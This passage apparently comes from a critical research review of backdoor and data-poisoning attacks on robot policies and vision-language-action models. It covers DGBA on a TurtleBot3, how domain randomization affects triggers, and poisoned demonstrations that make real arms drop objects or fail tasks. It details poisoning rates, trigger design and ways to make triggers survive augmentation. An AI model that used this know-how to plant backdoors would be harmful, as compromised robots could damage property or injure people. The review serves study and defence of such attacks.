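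The attack success rate for the unpoisoned policy is also missing. A robot that approaches an obstacle has to turn left or right, and a turn in the attacker's chosen direction might count as a success. The tables do not separate the four target behaviours, so they don't show how much of each rate could come from ordinary turns. This matters most for low rates such as SleeperNets' 21.3%, which could reflect a weak backdoor or mostly normal driving.

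### What each part of DGBA contributes

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the resulting PPO policies on the robot to see which parts mattered.

| Version of DGBA | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% poisoned | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch in training | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| Random choice of steps to poison | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| 10% poisoned | 88.7% | 87.3% |
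| 15% poisoned | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Replacing the generator with a single fixed patch caused the largest drop, 40 points. Leaving out the random distortions caused a 27-point drop. With a fixed patch, DGBA did worse than BadRL, so its lead over the older attacks appears to depend on the varied patches. The mud attack on lane detectors also worked better from new viewpoints when its trigger had varied in training.

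The comparison does not show that a diffusion model is necessary, because it compares many patches with a single fixed one. Assorted coloured squares might have worked as well. The result for the fixed patch could also depend on which pattern the researchers picked. Testing several fixed patterns, and a varied set from a simpler source, would answer both questions.

Choosing influential steps rather than random ones raised attack success by 32 points and lowered clean success by about one point. BadRL, the best of the older attacks here, also selects its steps, but by a different rule. In Atari games, it needed less than a thousandth of DGBA's poisoning rate.

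Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% added 5 points of attack success. Raising it to 15% added less than one more, and clean success fell to 81.6%. The small gains in attack success could be noise, since reliably distinguishing 83.5% from 88.7% would take roughly 700 trials of each policy. A customer who knew how well the robot should perform might notice the 7.5-point drop in clean success.

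### One set of results, two explanations

The study exists in two versions that explain the older attacks' weak results differently. The first, *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the control stack weakens backdoors developed in simulation. The revised version, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, argues that a fixed trigger becomes unreliable when the policy also uses sensors the attacker cannot influence. Both versions have identical results tables for PPO and TRPO. The sentence introducing the older attacks' failures is also nearly the same, but the revision describes the robots as having "multimodal observations" instead of "safety-constrained control stacks".

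Both explanations could be right, since the first version describes a robot with both a LiDAR and a control stack. But every attack faced both obstacles in every run. The researchers did not test the policies with the control stack off or train a camera-only policy, so their results cannot show how much either obstacle mattered.

One set of pictures, which appears in both versions, shows the robot driving forward after meeting the patch and colliding with an obstacle. The safety layer did not prevent this collision, which counts against a strong effect from the control stack. The safety layer may still have smoothed away weaker or less steady responses from the older attacks.

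Earlier simulations also make the explanation based on uncontrolled sensors less certain. Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on a simulated car that senses nearby objects with 16 LiDAR signals and measures its own motion. Their trigger set four of the LiDAR signals to a fixed value and let the rest of the observation vary. SleeperNets still succeeded 100% of the time, TrojDRL 87% and a version of BadRL 71%. This trigger was easier to learn than a printed patch, because the simulator delivered it exactly and the four values could never occur together in normal driving. Still, a fixed trigger can work when the attacker controls only part of the observation.

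A third possibility is that the older attacks had already failed in Gazebo, because they work poorly with continuous commands like those of the TurtleBot3 policy. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted two of them to continuous commands for the Daze paper, SleeperNets succeeded in at most 7.5% of triggered states on three standard simulated tasks, and TrojDRL in 20% to 66%. The trigger in those tasks was a single extra number in the observation, with no camera or control stack. SleeperNets can work with continuous commands, since it reached 99.8% on the simulated intersection. Still, its 21.3% on the TurtleBot3 may have little to do with hardware.

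The older attacks may also have lacked some of their usual capabilities. All three change rewards, which the attacker in the TurtleBot3 study supposedly cannot do. Either Huang and colleagues gave these attacks access that the study's own rules forbid, or the attacks ran without the mechanism that makes them work. BadRL also normally fits its trigger to each state and, at test time, shows it only at the most damaging moments, neither of which is possible with a sheet of paper on the floor.

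Success rates from other papers cannot replace the missing Gazebo results, because they depend so much on the set-up. TrojDRL succeeded in 27% of triggered states in the Atari game Breakout when Cui and colleagues poisoned 0.003% of the training steps, and in 99.8% when Rathbun and colleagues allowed ten times as much poisoning. The ranking of the attacks also changes with the set-up. In all six simulated tasks in the SleeperNets paper, SleeperNets beat TrojDRL, which beat BadRL, the reverse of their order on the TurtleBot3 with PPO.

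The camera may also have been the main difficulty. The simulated patch starts as a square in the image, but a real square on the floor looks flattened. If its far edge is 45 cm from the low, level camera assumed earlier, it looks a third as tall as it is wide. In the first version, Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result with a fixed patch to changes in viewpoint, light and background. These changes would affect the camera image even on a robot with no LiDAR and no safety layer.

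### Does randomness reduce variance?

The revised version offers a theoretical reason why varied patches should cope better with uncontrolled sensors. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ be the training loss with one fixed patch, where a low loss means that the policy's action is close to the target, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sto}}$ be the loss with patches drawn at random. In the notation used here, the claim is

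$$\operatorname{Var}_{r}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sto}}] \le \operatorname{Var}_{r}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}].$$

Huang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as a theorem. Taken literally, it is trivially true, because they define both losses as averages over all images and distance readings, so each is a single number with zero variance over $r$.

They presumably mean the loss for particular readings $r$, before averaging over them. Write $\ell(p, r)$ for the loss with patch $p$ and readings $r$. For any one policy, a related inequality does hold:

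$$\operatorname{Var}_{r}\big[\mathbb{E}_p\,\ell(p, r)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_p\big[\operatorname{Var}_{r}\,\ell(p, r)\big].$$

Averaging over patches evens out some of their differences, so the average loss varies no more than the loss for a typical patch, but it can vary more than the loss for one fixed patch. Suppose patch A has a loss of 0.2 both in open space and beside a wall, while patch B has a loss of 0 in open space and 1 beside a wall. An equal mixture has losses of 0.1 in open space and 0.6 beside a wall. If the two places are equally common, the mixture's loss has a variance of 0.0625, while patch A's loss has a variance of zero.

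The average is also the wrong quantity for the hardware test, which used a single printed patch, because how much the response varies from place to place depends on that patch alone. Nor does low variance show that the attack succeeded, since a policy that ignores the trigger everywhere has a constant loss and an attack success rate of zero.

The method also does nothing specific about the LiDAR. The generator takes the camera image as input, not the distance readings. Even with a fixed patch, the policy would meet many different readings in training and could learn to respond to the patch across them. Varied patches may help by stopping the policy from depending on one exact pattern of pixels, but that benefit concerns the camera, not the LiDAR.

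### How to separate the causes

An experimenter could find out where an attack on the existing policies fails by recording the camera image, the LiDAR scan, the policy's action and the command that reaches the motors at every step. If the action matches the attacker's target but the command does not, the fault is in the control stack. If the action does not match the target, the fault is earlier, in the sensor input or the policy.

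The experimenter could test the LiDAR's influence by feeding the policy a recorded image of the patch together with scans from other runs. If the action changes when only the scan changes, readings the attacker does not control affect the policy's response to the patch. The substitute scans should come from nearly the same spot, because pairing an image of a wall with a scan of open space would disrupt any policy.

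Researchers should also test the same policies in Gazebo, in scenes that match the real ones. This would supply the missing paired measurement with little extra work, since the simulator already exists. Each of the four possible causes should produce a different pattern of results.

| Main cause of failure | In Gazebo | Policy's action on the robot | Control stack off | LiDAR scan swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
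| Control stack | Works | Matches the target | Attack success rises | Little change |
| Uncontrolled sensors | Works with some scans | Misses with some scans | Little change | Action changes |
| Camera's view of the patch | Works | Misses | Little change | Little change |
| Backdoor poorly learned | Fails | Misses | Little change | Little change |

*The Gazebo column assumes a simulated robot without the control stack.*

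For the runs with the control stack off, the robot should drive slowly among soft obstacles. The experimenter should randomize the order of runs with the stack on and off, so that changing light or a draining battery affects both equally. Just under 100 runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 35% to 55%. The experimenter should report results separately for each target behaviour, because a safety layer that blocks driving into an obstacle would not be expected to block a stop. The robot should also drive past the same patch with an unpoisoned policy, to measure how often it turns in the target direction without a backdoor.

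Swapping scans shows only whether a trained policy responds to the LiDAR. Testing whether having a LiDAR makes a backdoor harder to plant would require training several policies with LiDAR and several without, then comparing attack success between the two groups, both in Gazebo and on the robot.

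## Whether domain randomization strengthens or weakens a trigger

Huang and colleagues varied their floor patch so that the TurtleBot3 would respond to a printed copy. People who train robots in simulators also vary what the robot sees, usually the whole scene, for ordinary engineering reasons. This routine randomization could make a hidden trigger more reliable on hardware or stop the policy from learning it.

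Developers who train robots in simulation are unlikely to go without domain randomization. *VLK* (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy on rendered images and tested it in simulation under changing light and camera positions. The robot succeeded in 41% of walking tests when training included no visual randomization, 48% when it varied only the camera, 87% when it varied only the lighting, and 90% when it varied both. A backdoor from a simulator will therefore often have to survive heavy randomization before it reaches a robot.

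### Varying the trigger and varying the scene

Let $g$ be a random change in appearance, such as a darker exposure or a steeper viewing angle, and let $G$ be the distribution of changes that the attacker expects. The attacker wants the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\Big[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(g(\delta(s))),\, a^+\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the target action. A policy with a low average loss responds to the trigger under most of these changes, not just to one exact version of it. Huang and colleagues used a narrower form, in which $g$ distorts the patch and leaves the rest of the image alone.

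The victim, who does not know about the tampering, varies the light, textures and camera position across all frames, with or without a trigger.

Whether domain randomization also varies the trigger depends on when the attacker inserts it. If the trigger is an object in the simulated scene, the victim's varied lighting falls on it too, so the attacker doesn't have to vary it. If the attacker's code overwrites pixels after the simulator draws the image, the trigger stays constant while everything around it changes. The policy can probably learn such a trigger easily, but its training images don't show the trigger in the shadows and at the odd angles of a real room. Rathbun and colleagues point out that heavy randomization can also make tampering harder to notice.

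### Which action accompanies the variation

The case for an effect in either direction rests on four steps.

1. Training teaches a policy to ignore whatever varies without changing the right action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes domain randomization in these terms, as promoting invariance to features of a particular environment.
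2. In a poisoned frame, the action that training favours is the target action.
3. If the trigger's appearance varies and the target action always accompanies it, the policy learns to ignore the differences and respond to every version.
4. If things that resemble the trigger appear with normal actions, the policy learns to ignore them, and it may come to ignore the trigger too.

The same randomized simulator can do both. Varied lighting on a trigger in the scene belongs under step 3. Step 4 is more likely when the simulator scatters irrelevant objects around the room, which Muratore and colleagues mention as important for coping with new surroundings. If the trigger is a coloured square, some of those objects may look like it.

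A small calculation shows how much look-alikes could matter. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training frames, and look-alikes appear with normal actions in a share $q$ of the clean frames. Among all frames that contain the trigger or a look-alike, the share with the target action is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,q}.$$

| Clean frames with a look-alike | Share with the target action | Average command |
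|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.09 |

*The last column assumes a target command of 1 and a normal command of 0.*

A policy that cannot tell the look-alikes from the trigger will output roughly the average of their commands if training minimises squared error. With the Daze paper's tolerance of 0.2, the backdoor works only in the top row. Reinforcement learning weights these cases by reward as well as frequency, so the point where the backdoor stops working could come earlier or later.

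This calculation depends on the policy confusing the trigger with its look-alikes. If the policy can tell them apart, look-alikes make the backdoor more selective without weakening it. Ordinary glasses in the clean photographs had this effect on the sunglasses backdoor of Wenger and colleagues. *FlowHijack* (2026) reports a similar result for a VLA policy whose trigger was an upside-down cup. When the cup stood upright or lay on its side, the attack success rate stayed near 10% and the model did its normal task. Upright cups are common in ordinary scenes, so the training data probably paired them with normal actions.

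### When the attacker varies the trigger

The only hardware evidence from a robot policy comes from DGBA. When Huang and colleagues left out the random distortions of the patch, the attack's success rate on the TurtleBot3 fell from 83.5% to 56.7%, while clean success hardly changed (89.1% with distortions, 88.5% without). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even at the smallest trial counts that fit these rates, but a bad training run could account for some of it.

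It is less clear which distortions helped. The paper's main text includes changes of perspective, rotation and colour, but the appendix omits these and lists changes in brightness and contrast, each by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, a rectangle that hides part of the patch a quarter of the time, and a change of scale. As the appendix describes it, the scale change resizes the patch and then returns it to 16×16 pixels, which can blur it but leaves it the same size in the image. If the appendix is right, the policy was never trained on tilted, larger or smaller patches, and the gain came from varied light, sharpness and obstruction.

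The policy trained without distortions may also have learned the trigger poorly in the first place, and there is no simulator result to rule this out. The older attacks used the same distortions in training and still did worse than DGBA, so distortion alone was not enough to match it.

Work on image classifiers supports the idea that varying a trigger during training strengthens it. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) found that a slight change in a trigger's position or appearance could sharply reduce an attack's success. Randomly transforming every poisoned image before training made the trigger robust to such changes, and attacks trained this way could still work in the physical world where standard ones failed. Daze's robots also trained on a plus sign that varied slightly, but no policy trained on a constant plus sign was tested on a robot.

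### When the victim varies the images

All the direct evidence on randomization by the victim comes from image classifiers and object detectors, where it usually means augmenting the training images with random crops, flips, rotations or colour changes. The victim normally does this after the attacker has edited the images, so it distorts the trigger as well.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the same augmentation can defeat one trigger and help another. They attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They kept the correct labels on the poisoned pictures but made the pictures harder to recognise, so that the classifier would rely on the trigger, a 3×3-pixel pattern in one corner. The augmentation flipped pictures from left to right, which moves the pattern to the other side, and cropped them by up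 to two pixels, which can remove most of it.

Augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially ineffective. Turner and colleagues then put mirrored copies of the pattern in all four corners, so that every flip and crop left a usable copy. The two triggers performed about equally well without augmentation, but augmentation made the four-corner version more successful. The researchers suggest that augmentation made the pictures harder to classify, so the classifier relied more on the trigger. They plotted this comparison only for frogs as the target class, so the size of the increase may differ for other classes.

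Other forms of augmentation change the link between trigger and label. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor and raised accuracy on clean pictures by 9%. In the harshest test in *DP-InstaHide* (2021), where every picture of the target class carried the trigger, CutMix cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. With Mixup, which blends two whole pictures and their labels, the rate was 99.8%.

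The look-alike argument could explain the difference. When CutMix pastes a small rectangle containing the trigger into a clean picture, the trigger stays at full strength but the label belongs mostly to another class. Mixup scales the trigger and the target label by the same proportion, so a half-strength trigger comes with half of the target label.

Two other papers report related results, but neither isolates the effect of randomized training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), the success rates of two backdoor attacks fell by 85 and 58 percentage points after the researchers added both augmentation and data normalization. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) distorted test pictures and found that attack success varied widely with the kind of distortion. Their results show how well a finished backdoor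 tolerates distortion.

The clearest measurements come from *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used rotation as the trigger. The researchers rotated pictures of stop signs by a chosen angle and labelled them as 20 km/h speed limits. About ten such pictures in a training set of 39,211 were enough to plant the backdoor. The researchers then varied how far the victim's data augmentation rotated every training picture.

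| Victim's random rotation | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 73% | 79% | 86% |
| Up to 15° either way | 0% | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Up to 30° either way | 0% | 0% | 73% | 97% |
| Up to 45° either way | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% |

*Attack success rates on edited pictures of stop signs.*

Augmentation defeated the trigger at every angle within its range, because it produced many correctly labelled stop signs at the same angles. It did little against triggers at angles outside that range, and in several cases the attack succeeded more often.

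Augmentation could also shift the angles that triggered the backdoor. In a second version of the attack, which used many kinds of sign, Wu and colleagues measured success at every angle. With a 30° trigger and no augmentation, the attack succeeded at least half the time between 25° and 45°. When augmentation rotated the training signs by up to 45°, the attack almost never worked at 30°, but it succeeded at least half the time between 65° and 80°. The augmentation had spread the poisoned signs from −15° to 75°, while the clean signs covered only −45° to 45°, so a sign turned beyond 45° was nearly always a poisoned one. An attacker whose 30° trigger had stopped working could therefore turn the sign further. For a 90° trigger, augmentation widened the range from 75°–110° to 60°–135°.

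Rotating images through the full 360 degrees removed the backdoor at every trigger angle tested. The researchers note that this usually lowers accuracy, because an arrow on a traffic sign has a different meaning when it points the other way.

Rotation worked less well as a defence for object detectors. Wu and colleagues pasted tilted bottles into upright scenes and labelled them as people. Rotating whole pictures by up to 45° lowered the success rate of a 15° trigger only from 99.0% to 94.2%, while the share of upright bottles detected fell from 69.0% to 28.3%. They suggest the detector still recognised the bottle's tilt relative to the rest of the picture, which rotating the whole picture does not change. Augmentation has to vary the feature that the backdoor depends on.

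The team also photographed a real stop sign at each angle. With a slightly higher poisoning rate, the attack succeeded in 52% of pictures at 15° and 94% at 45°. But none of these classifiers had trained with rotation augmentation, so the test does not show whether the shifted angles would work on a real sign.

### Randomization that removes colour

Domain randomization may teach a policy to ignore a whole kind of information, such as colour, and any trigger that depends on that information would then fail. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA model with no backdoor, on images whose hue was shifted to any value and whose brightness was multiplied by anything from 0.2 to 3. This protected the model well from a coloured spotlight that otherwise cut its success in simulation to zero.

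However, the protected model had largely stopped using colour. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour images and 90.5% with grey ones, while an ordinary SmolVLA fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The researchers then tested each model on a real arm in 80 trials under normal light, telling it to pick up either a red or a blue ball. The ordinary model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the colour-randomized model in 48.8%. About nine in ten of the colour-randomized model's failures involved the wrong ball. A third model, trained with the same variation in brightness and saturation but a fixed hue, succeeded in 95.0%.

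The effect was much weaker in a second VLA model, π0.5, which succeeded in 47.5% of trials with ordinary training and 40.0% with colour randomization. That difference could be chance. Even with ordinary training, the model often confused the two colours.

Shifting the hue made a red ball look blue while the instruction and the recorded movement stayed the same, so colour no longer predicted the right action. A trigger that differs from harmless objects only in colour, such as a red sticker, could lose its effect in the same way, because random hues would turn some ordinary blue stickers red in clean frames. A sticker with an unusual shape would probably still work, perhaps in any colour. These are predictions, since Watanabe and colleagues did not plant a trigger.

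No published study appears to vary the domain randomization of a backdoored robot policy and measure the attack success rate. The rotation experiments come closest, but they used classifiers and detectors. *Lilith* (2026) studies backdoors whose triggers differ between training and use, and describes the conditions for this generalization as insufficiently understood. A direct test would plant the same trigger at the same poisoning rate in several policies, changing the training lighting, camera positions and irrelevant objects one factor at a time. It would then measure attack success and false activation in the simulator and on the robot.

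### Objects that fool an untampered policy

Paired results from simulation and hardware do exist for a related attack. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, designed patterned objects that draw a robot's gripper away from what it should reach for. They optimised the object's surface pattern $T$ by solving

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(T, \tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the distance and direction from which the gripper's camera sees the object, and $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the policy steers towards it. This averages over changing views as the backdoor attacker's objective does, but the attacker adjusts the object and leaves the policy alone. A backdoor attacker instead changes the policy during training, and can then use a plain piece of foam as the trigger.

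The researchers also varied the lighting while optimising the pattern. They then made the objects and tested them on a Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each combination of object and task. An attack succeeded if the gripper came within 10 cm of the patterned object and nothing else was closer.

| Proper target | Patterned object | Simulation | Real robot | Exact 95% interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
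| Soup can | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 41% to 77% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 54% to 88% |
| Cube | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 31% to 69% |
| Cube | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 34% to 72% |

The average fell from 74% to 59%. The losses on the cube task are probably not due to chance, though those on the soup-can task could be. The pairs may not match exactly, because the paper describes the simulated gripper as a free-floating gripper from a different robot, the Panda.

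The 15-point loss here is not a reliable guide to how much a backdoor would lose. A patterned object exploits weaknesses that the policy already has, and small errors in printing or lighting can spoil the pattern. A backdoored policy has been trained to recognise its trigger, so it might tolerate more variation if its training covered the kinds it encounters.

Varying the viewpoint also has limits. In simulation, Lee and colleagues optimised a flat patch and a solid object in the same way. Seen nearly straight on, the patch succeeded 73% of the time and the object 78%. At angles between 70° and 90°, the patch succeeded 11% of the time and the object 34%. Training on steep views cannot restore detail that the camera no longer records, so a backdoor that uses a flat print would also be limited at these angles.

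## Robot arms trained on demonstrations that show the trigger

Lee and colleagues had to fool a policy that had never seen their patterned objects. An attacker who poisons demonstrations has an easier job, because the policy learns the trigger through the robot's own cameras. The training images already contain the lens distortion, table reflections and room lighting. If the test is at the same table, the trigger looks nearly the same as it did in training. Success on such an arm therefore shows that the backdoor works on hardware, but not how much less effective it would be if the policy had learned it from simulated or edited images.

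### Dropped parts on two industrial arms

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* tested two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The policy was ACT, which predicts short sequences of arm movements from camera images. The researchers altered five demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 10%, which implies a total of about 50. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view, away from the parts the arm handled.

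In one task, the arm sorted grey and black screws into two containers. In the other, it moved items from the table to a tray and arranged them by colour.

| | FANUC: proper task, no trigger | FANUC: attack, with trigger | xArm: proper task, no trigger | xArm: attack, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Filling the tray | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

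Across the four combinations of arm and task, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs (90%, exact 95% confidence interval 76% to 97%). The differences between arms and tasks are too small to interpret.

The control stack did little to hinder the attack, because the researchers chose a target behaviour that it would allow. Industrial controllers clip or reject movements that exceed limits on speed, torque or joint position. In the study's pictures, the arm drops a black screw or some solder wire while lifting it. Opening the gripper is a normal command, so a controller would need information about the task to detect that the gripper should have stayed closed.

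The paper describes the target behaviour inconsistently, as placing an object in the wrong container in the main text and as dropping it in the captions. Accidental drops could explain only a few of the 36 successes, because only 3 of the 40 runs without a trigger failed for any reason. The researchers did not report how an unpoisoned policy behaved with the same objects on the table.

It is also unclear how the triggers got into the training data. The researchers write that they "inject" a trigger into existing demonstrations, which could mean that they edited it into the images. If so, the result would be more impressive, because a backdoor learned from edited images would have worked with a real object.

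A test of a defence gives some evidence that the objects caused the behaviour. The researchers hid suspicious areas of the image from the policy. In five sorting runs with the trigger present, the attack then succeeded once, and the arm completed its proper task all five times. These counts overlap, so the arm may have recovered from the attack in one run, or the counts may come from separate runs.

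### A blue cube on a Franka arm

Two papers from overlapping teams at Fudan University tested backdoor attacks on a VLA model called π0-fast, using a Franka Emika arm and a blue cube as the trigger. Both poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and ran 200 trials, but one reported an attack success rate of 50% and the other 20%.

The higher figure comes from *AttackVLA* by Li, Zhao and colleagues. The arm's ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate. If the cube was on the table and the instruction contained the word "magic", the arm had to pick up a piece of fried chicken instead. One backdoored model had to put the chicken in a rubbish bin, and the other on the plate. The 50% is the average for the two models, with an exact interval of 43% to 57% if all 200 trials belonged to this attack.

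An attack counted as successful only if the arm carried out the whole sequence. The arm completed just 60% of its ordinary tasks, so in some of the failed attacks it may have recognised the trigger but mishandled the chicken. The cube and the word always appeared together, so the result does not show how well the cube would work alone. In simulation, the word alone worked better than an object alone.

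In simulation, the average for the same base model was 48%, almost the same as on the arm. This is not evidence that the trigger transferred without loss, because the simulated trigger was a popcorn container, the tasks were different, and the researchers trained separate models for the two settings.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the lower figure in *DropVLA*, whose backdoor makes the gripper open while it is carrying something. In simulation, they tested OpenVLA with a red circle painted in the top-left corner of the camera image. The attack succeeded in 98.7% of episodes even with a poisoning rate of 0.31%, about one demonstration out of 432. They then changed the circle at test time, using models trained with more poisoned data.

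| Change at test time | Trained on the circle alone | Trained on the circle and a word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% |
| Paler, triangular or twice as large | 99.5% | 100% |
| Moved to the bottom right | 85.5% | 100% |
| Moved to the centre | 0.5% | 31% |
| Removed | 0% | 1% |

*Attack success rates over 200 simulated episodes per case. Each change of appearance was tested separately.*

The attack worked much better with the trigger in the bottom-right corner than in the centre, even though the centre is closer to the trigger's training position in the top-left corner. This doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the trigger has to stay near its training position. The policy may have learned to respond to a red mark against the background near the edges, but not to one among the objects and the gripper. Xu and colleagues had also switched off the usual image augmentation, so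 training did little to make the policy tolerate a shift in the trigger's position.

On the Franka arm, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials, with an exact interval of 15% to 26%. The cube was in the same place as in the poisoned demonstrations, but the camera's view changed as the arm moved. If a camera on the arm had a 60° field of view and took images 256 pixels wide, moving it 10 cm sideways would shift a cube 50 cm away by about 44 pixels, a sixth of the image's width.

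Xu and colleagues say the weaker result is consistent with this shift. The shift may have contributed, but the camera would also have moved during the poisoned demonstrations, so the policy should have seen the cube in many parts of the image.

The timing of the trigger could matter as much. In simulation, the circle appeared at the moment the arm lifted an object, and the gripper had to open within 0.05 seconds. A cube that sits on the table from the start doesn't mark a particular moment to open the gripper. Opening the gripper once is enough to drop the load, and the policy can do so at many points in each run. A 20% success rate per run therefore suggests that the cube had very little influence at any one moment.

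Even the 20% may include some accidental drops, because Xu and colleagues do not report how often the physical arm drops objects when the cube is absent. They refer to a separate definition of success for the physical trials but do not state it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also report a 20% success rate over 200 trials for an attack they call TabVLA. TabVLA is an earlier name for DropVLA, and both papers use the same arm, model, cube and poisoning rate, so they probably describe one experiment. The researchers say they counted a trial as a success if the arm stayed still throughout, but their picture of the attack shows the arm dropping the chicken halfway through the task.

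### Attacks that only need the arm to fail

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) try only to make the arm fail at its task, which is easier than making it perform a chosen movement. Their method trains the model's image-processing component to give very different outputs with and without the trigger, and trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The attacker therefore has to control the training process, as a model supplier would.

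One of BadVLA's triggers is a red mug rendered in the LIBERO simulator, though other papers class it as a physical object. When Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack in LIBERO, each of three VLA models failed about 98% of its tasks on average with the mug in view. They did not try it on their Franka arm.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied BadVLA's method to a real robot to test a defence. They used a six-joint Piper X arm, with one camera above the table and another on the wrist. The policy was π0.5, a newer relative of the model on the Franka arm, and the trigger was a purple wooden block. In one task, the arm put toy strawberries in a bowl. In the other, it placed an orange block on a plate and stacked a red block on top.

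| | Strawberries | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned policy, no trigger | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Backdoored policy, purple block present | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Same, with the defence switched on | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

*Runs in which the arm completed its proper task.*

With the trigger present and no defence, the arm failed in 29 of 30 runs on each task (exact confidence interval for the failure rate, 83% to 99.9%). In simulation, a backdoored π0.5 similarly completed at most 0.6% of its LIBERO tasks with the trigger present, though the tasks were different and the policy was trained separately.

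Fu and colleagues did not test the unpoisoned policy with the purple block. An extra block could disrupt any policy that stacks coloured blocks, but this effect alone is unlikely to cause 29 failures in 30 runs. In the simulated control by Huang, Chen and colleagues, a trigger object seemed to cause few extra failures in an unpoisoned OpenVLA.

The defence finds the part of the image that seems to cause the abnormal behaviour and fills it in with plausible background. Its success confirms that the sight of the block caused most of the failures. This does not show whether the block triggered a backdoor or simply distracted the policy, because hiding a distracting object would also help a policy with no backdoor.

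On the strawberry task, the attack reduced the policy's successful runs without the trigger from 26 to 17. A customer who knew how well the arm should perform would probably notice the drop. The researchers also poisoned the data heavily, starting with 200 clean demonstrations per task and adding 200 with the trigger. Between a third and a half of the demonstrations therefore showed the trigger, depending on whether the added 200 covered one task or both.

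### Triggers in random places

In most of these tests, the trigger stayed in one place, but Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, placed theirs at random positions in the camera's view. The triggers were a red bottle cap, a circular block and a chessboard pattern. Their main robot was a desktop machine with two arms, dexterous hands and a camera on its head. It learned to grasp a drink can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands. The triggers were meant to cause dangerous movements, such as hitting a teddy bear or colliding with the table.

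The researchers tested two VLA models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, on each task with the chessboard. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 27 to 29 of 30 trials for each of the eight combinations of model and task, or 224 of 240 trials (93%) in total. The researchers repositioned the scene at random for each trial. They do not report results by position, but an attack that failed across much of the view could hardly have succeeded so often.

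Three features of the set-up made the trigger easier to recognise. The chessboard covered 10% of the view, nearly three times the share of DGBA's floor patch. To cover that much of a 4:3 image with a 60° field of view, a square pattern 60 cm from the camera would need to be about 19 cm wide. The poisoned data also showed the trigger in random positions, which trained the policies to detect it anywhere in the view. Finally, each demonstration pairs one image, taken before the arm moves, with a complete sequence of joint positions. If the policies worked the same way in the tests, they had to recognise the trigger only once, from a still camera.

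The poisoning was heavy here too, although the exact rate is uncertain. The paper gives 30%, but describes 40 clean demonstrations and 60 with triggers (20 per trigger) for each task on each robot. The researchers may have trained each model on the clean demonstrations and those for a single trigger, which would make the rate 33%.

The description also leaves some doubt about whether the tests used a real chessboard. The researchers specify where the trigger appears in the image and how much of the view it fills, both of which are easier to control by editing a picture than by moving an object. If they edited the chessboard into the images at test time, the 93% would show that the arm carries out the target behaviour, but not that the policy recognises a real chessboard.

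### A backdoor outside the policy

The attack in *Robot Collapse*, which other papers call TrojanRobot, uses a malicious module instead of poisoned demonstrations of arm movements. When the module detects the trigger, it makes the system look for the wrong thing, and the rest of the software, which still works normally, moves the arm to the wrong place. Wang, Pan and colleagues tested the attack on a UR3e arm with 18 instructions and control systems built on four vision-language models.

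A trigger can therefore affect a real arm through perception alone. The experiment is weaker evidence about learned control policies, because the module only has to change which object the arm goes to, while a backdoored VLA model has to produce the harmful movement itself, often over hundreds of steps. In this respect, TrojanRobot is closer to the poisoned driving program on the Hooke chassis than to a backdoored VLA model.

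### Size and colour in the LIBERO simulator

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed tests of object triggers for arms, using an attack called GoBA. Despite the words "Physical Objects" in the title, every object is a 3D model in LIBERO. Human operators recorded the poisoned demonstrations by steering a simulated arm. The demonstrations on the project page are also simulated, and neither the paper nor the page reports a test on a real robot.

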